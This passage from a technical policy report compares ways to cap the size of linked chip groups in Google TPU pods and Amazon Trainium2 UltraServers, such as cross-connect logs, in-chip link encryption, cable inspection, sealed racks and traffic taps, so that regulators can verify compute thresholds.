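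The group has 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8 blocks, or 512 chips. The search would give the same number if the Pod Manager had arranged the blocks in a long row or a twisted torus.

The record also shows how long a group stayed together, which puts a ceiling on the work it can have done. A TPU v4 chip performs at most about 270 trillion operations a second. To reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, 512 of these chips would need at least

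10²⁵ / (512 × 270 × 10¹²) ≈ 72 million seconds

or 2.3 years. If the job lasted a month, an inspector could rule out a run of that size without looking at any of the developer's data. A developer can save a model and continue training it in another group, though, so the inspector would have to add up all the groups that one developer used.

A regulator could turn the record into a limit. The Pod Manager already rejects a set of blocks if a port it needs is faulty. It could also run the search on the requested wiring and reject any group larger than the cap. With a cap of 128 chips, the size of Scher and Thiergart's capped group, it would let blocks join in pairs and reject the 512-chip job before any mirror moved. The cap could rise only in steps of 64 chips, because the optical switches don't control the copper links inside a block.

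This check should be cheap. Even 100,000 changes, at 16 bytes each, would add only 1.6 megabytes a day to the log. Google could add the check to existing pods through software, without new chips or cables. Most of the cost would probably come from protecting the log and the controller against tampering, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of that.

The record, like the switches themselves, contains no information about the workload. A cap based on the record would still need a throttle on the servers' ordinary network connections.

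The record is also only as accurate as Google's database of which fibre leads to which block. Existing equipment could help to check both. Cameras in the optical switches show where the mirrors actually point, and the healthd program on each server constantly compares the cables it finds with those in the database. But Google runs all of this, so an outside inspector would still want to trace some fibres by hand. The record would also have to cover all 48 switches in a TPU v4 pod, because a single cross-connect missing from it could join two groups at 50 gigabytes a second, 400 times Lucid Computing's cap.

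A fixed torus has no controller and no cross-connects to record, so for Trainium2 or a pod like Google's old TPU v3, a regulator has to look at the chips or the cables.

### Limits inside the chip

In a torus, the AI chips forward all the traffic themselves, so a limit in the chip would cover both copper and optical links. It would also work in a fixed torus.

TPU v4 already has ways to keep a link closed. A link starts to carry data only when the software at both ends requests it and the hardware confirms both requests. If one end shuts down, the system shuts down the other. The healthd program can close a link and bar every job from using it. When a job needs just one chip, Google's software turns off that chip's links to the others on its server. Google built these controls for repairs and for keeping jobs apart, and it could change any of them, so a regulator would need a version that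 the operator could not alter.

Limiting which links may open is more effective than limiting the chip's forwarding tables. A regulator could require Google to leave out the table entries for chips outside the permitted group, but a ring all-reduce through the whole pod would still work, because each chip sends only to a neighbour.

Encryption could provide that control, through the decryption keys that O'Gara and colleagues discuss. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out a procedure for this. Their design, known as flexHEG, adds a small processor that checks whether an accelerator follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects both from tampering. The group forms as follows:

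1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. The added processor at each chip finds its own partners in this declaration and asks an outside authority for permission to send to them.
3. If the authority agrees, it returns a certificate and the partners' public keys. Anyone can use a public key to encrypt a message, but only the chip with the matching private key can read it.
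4. The processor creates a random session key for the chip's outgoing data. It encrypts this key separately for each approved partner and sends it to them.
5. The partners recover the session key and use it to decrypt the data that follows.

A chip outside the group might still receive the data but could not read it. In a torus, the destination address would have to stay unencrypted so that the chips along the route could forward each packet.

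The authority has to look at the whole declaration, not just the number of partners each chip has. In a ring of 9,600 chips, every chip sends to only one other, so the ring would pass a rule that let each chip have up to a few hundred partners, as one version of the adjustable cap does. The authority can catch the ring by running the same search for connected groups that works on cross-connects. Because the declaration lists individual chips, this search could also find groups smaller than a block.

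Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating data takes about 75 operations per byte. For all the NVLink traffic of an Nvidia H100, that comes to

900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power, if the chip did the work with its ordinary circuits. The same calculation for a TPU 8t, with 2.4 terabytes a second of direct links and about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8 bits, also gives about 3%. Dedicated encryption circuits would leave the computing power free but take up space on the chip. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would consider an added cost of 1% to 2% significant in ordinary circumstances, and 5% if regulations required it, so link encryption might be acceptable under a rule but is unlikely to spread without one.

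Neither Google nor Amazon encrypts the links between its AI chips, according to Cankaya. Adding encryption circuits means designing a new chip, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years. After the new chips came out, the older ones would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a manufacturer that began today would finish between 2030 and 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate for a meter that counts operations inside the chip, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use.

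These estimates could be too long or too short for a particular case. Google and Amazon each design both the chip and its network, so they would have fewer companies to coordinate than the industry as a whole. But old chips can still do a lot of training after they stop mattering at the frontier. A rule meant to stop every run above 10²⁵ operations would therefore take longer to work, unless it covered the old chips in some other way. O'Gara and colleagues consider changes to chip designs less promising for this reason and prefer measures that operators can add to existing hardware.

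Petrie and Aarne describe two faster routes. The manufacturer could change the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip's basic functions, but the security of that change would depend on the chip's existing protection. Operators could also replace the network card, a separate part, with one that encrypts or blocks traffic. In a switchless pod, however, the network card handles only the server's connection to the data centre. The direct links between chips bypass it, so it could limit traffic into and out of the pod but could not divide the pod.

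Governments would also have to trust that the chip is secure against an owner with unlimited access to it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion.

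### Cables, cameras and sealed racks

An inspector can see which chips a cable joins, and chips with no cable between them cannot exchange data directly. This makes inspection the simplest way to limit a switchless cluster. Ansari rates it as ready to use now. Scher and Thiergart note that unplugging cables would enforce a limit on communication, but they prefer equipment that can change speed because it would be more convenient in the long run.

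Unplugging the 96 fibres of a TPU v4 block would make it a capped group but also turn it from a torus into a mesh. Technicians could restore the torus by joining opposite faces with 48 fixed cables. The block would then work at full speed, but Google could no longer replace a broken block in a large job or combine blocks for different customers.

If Google wired a TPU 8t pod of 150 blocks in the same way, the pod would have 14,400 of these fibres. At ten seconds per fibre, an inspector would need 40 hours to check that they were all disconnected.

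If the fibres stay in place and the regulator relies on the Pod Manager's record, inspectors have to check that each fibre leads where the database shows. They could do this by sampling. Suppose 1% of the 6,144 fibres in a TPU v4 pod led somewhere else. An inspector who traced 300 fibres at random would find at least one of the wrong ones with a probability of about

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A sample of this size would show whether the database was broadly accurate, but it would probably miss a single wrong fibre.

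Trainium2 is easier to inspect. An UltraServer fits in two neighbouring racks, and its 16 rings of four chips have 64 links between servers. The torus uses all six of each chip's links, so an inspector would mainly have to confirm that no cable from these rings leads to another UltraServer.

Ansari points out that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart would add security cameras and visits at random times. They give no total cost, but expect the main expenses to be inspectors and physical security rather than new equipment.

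Governments could also seal the equipment. Petrie and Aarne explain that an enclosure could surround a single chip, a rack or a whole data centre. A simple enclosure would show signs of tampering, while a more advanced one could disable the chips when it detected an intrusion. Large enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but they contain more parts that can fail.

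Failures are a particular problem for a torus. With 0.08% of TPU v4 servers failing each day, a block of 16 servers in one rack would have a failure about every

1 / (16 × 0.0008) ≈ 78 days

If every failure needed a technician, someone would have to break the seal four or five times a year. A pod has 64 such racks, so at least one would need opening on most days. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips inside the enclosure so that the rest can keep working after a failure. They note that this is easier in a rack like Nvidia's, where every chip connects to central switches, than in Google's grid, where a broken chip interrupts the routes that pass through it.

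Like the cross-connect record, cable inspection gives no information about the workload, and it cannot detect hidden radio links.

### Taps on fibre and copper

A tap can provide evidence about the workload because it copies the data being sent. On an optical fibre, this takes only a passive splitter, which usually sends 5% or 10% of the light to a detector. The splitter adds no processing delay and cannot change the data. It also cannot block traffic, so it can reveal a violation but not prevent one.

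A large cluster produces far too much data for the taps to store. Cankaya would have them keep a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, with a time stamp. The operator would keep the original data, and an inspector could later ask for a piece of it and check it against its hash. There is too much traffic between chips even to hash it all, and the operator could not store all the originals. Cankaya would install splitters on every link but record only a small random sample of this traffic, including the data itself. About 200 terabits a second can pass between a group of 256 H100s and the rest of the cluster. A 0.01% sample would be 20 gigabits a second, which one programmable chip could process.

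Cankaya estimates the cost of taps at three places, as a share of the cost of the whole data centre:

| Where the taps are | What they record | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Users' requests, answers and operators' commands | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data and saved copies of models | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Optical links between groups of chips | Gradients and other intermediate results | 0.2% to 1.5% |

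The cost at the edge is low because little data enters or leaves the building. Cankaya calculates the traffic of a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, multiplies it by 100 to be safe, and finds that it would require 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers at $450 each. Together they cost $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for the data centre. Taps at the edge could also delay or block traffic, since a slightly later answer hardly matters to a user.

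Cankaya estimates that taps on the optical links between groups of 256 GPUs would cost $25,000 per group, about 0.2% of the group's $12 million price. The higher figures are for links closer to the chips, where operators might have to replace many transceivers. All these estimates cover parts only and leave out the guards, cameras and enclosures that would stop an operator from routing data around the taps.

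Google's pods are a difficult case because their optics weaken the signal. Light is lost in the optical switches and in the circulators that let each fibre carry light in both directions, and Cankaya concludes that too little may be left for a splitter. The amount of data is not the problem. A TPU v4 pod has 3,072 optical connections, which each carry at most 50 gigabytes a second in each direction, or about 2,500 terabits a second in total. On Cankaya's figures, the links of 4,096 H100s could carry about 3,300 terabits a second.

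Google could use separate fibres for the two directions, but this would double the number of optical switches. Cankaya suggests that faster transceivers might avoid this by carrying the same data over fewer fibres.

Taps on those fibres would miss the copper links inside each block, which make up three-quarters of the links in a full TPU v4 pod. This matters less for a rule about group size, because any job larger than 64 chips has to send data through the fibres. A sample from the fibres could show that several blocks were training a model together, but not what a single block was doing on its own.

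Tapping a copper link requires decoding an electrical signal that may be very weak at the newest speeds. A torus could not use the monitoring switch chip described earlier, but Cankaya also suggests a retimer, a device in the cable that restores the signal and passes it on. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds, roughly 6% of the microsecond or so that a hop between TPUs takes. This delay would hardly affect the large transfers of a ring all-reduce. However, retimers have no port for copying data, so their manufacturers would have to add one. The links between Trainium2 servers could be a convenient place for such a device, since their active copper cables already contain electronics that restore the signal.

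Baker and colleagues agree that operators could add taps to existing clusters, but stress that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the AI chip. Their assessment fits Cankaya's cost range. Taps between racks or large groups are cheap and need few changes, while a complete view of the traffic between individual chips would need help from the companies that make the chips, boards or cables. In a torus, most links would need that help because they are copper.

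They also list analysis of the traffic between chips as an unsolved problem. Even with access to all of it, nobody has yet shown how to verify that a cluster ran only the workload its operator declared. Cankaya's figures therefore cover only the collection of evidence, not a complete system that could detect a forbidden training run.

Encrypting links can also conflict with tapping them. A tap can currently read the data between TPUs or Trainium2 chips because the links are not encrypted. If a regulator used link keys to enforce a cap, the operator would have to save the keys and hand them over so that inspectors could read the tapped data. If the hardware hid the keys even from the operator, nobody could read the data the tap recorded.

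Cankaya estimates that taps on the links between chips worldwide would need about 390,000 optical switches to select fibres at random. Manufacturers made about 10,000 optical switches in 2023, and one forecast expects more than 50,000 a year by 2029. At 50,000 a year, production would take almost eight years. Cankaya therefore proposes starting at the edge of the data centre, then adding the storage network, and finally the links between chips.

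### Choosing limits for a TPU pod and an UltraServer

| Option | TPU pod | Trainium2 UltraServer | Can it block traffic? | Works on existing hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-connect record | Shows which blocks are joined | Not available | Yes, through the Pod Manager | Yes |
| Link keys in the chip | Could cap groups of any size | Could cap groups of any size | Yes | No |
| Cable inspection | Thousands of fibres | 64 links between servers | Yes, if cables are removed | Yes |
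| Taps inside the group | Too little light to spare on the fibres | Needs a new device for copper | No | Not without new parts |
| Taps on storage and at the edge | Record saved models and users' requests | The same | At the edge only | Yes |

For a TPU pod, the quickest option is to put the cap in the Pod Manager, add throttles to the servers' ordinary network connections, and have inspectors check the fibres. Taps on the storage network would provide some of the evidence about the workload that the cross-connects don't, because a group training a model saves new copies of it regularly, while a group serving users mostly loads a finished model and keeps it.

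A Trainium2 UltraServer needs much less checking, because throttles and ordinary taps on Amazon's Ethernet network would already cover any larger group. Inspectors only have to check that nobody has extended the torus with extra cables. Even if they missed a torus of 256 chips, the largest that Patel and colleagues thought practical without optical links, it would take more than 40 years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

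The same mistake would be much more serious in a TPU pod. A full TPU 8t pod could reach that threshold in 48 days at 8-bit precision, starting and finishing a run between two quarterly inspections. A regulator who leaves the optical switches in place therefore needs a continuous record of the cross-connects, and site visits can only check that record. If technicians remove the fibres instead, cameras can show whether anyone puts them back.
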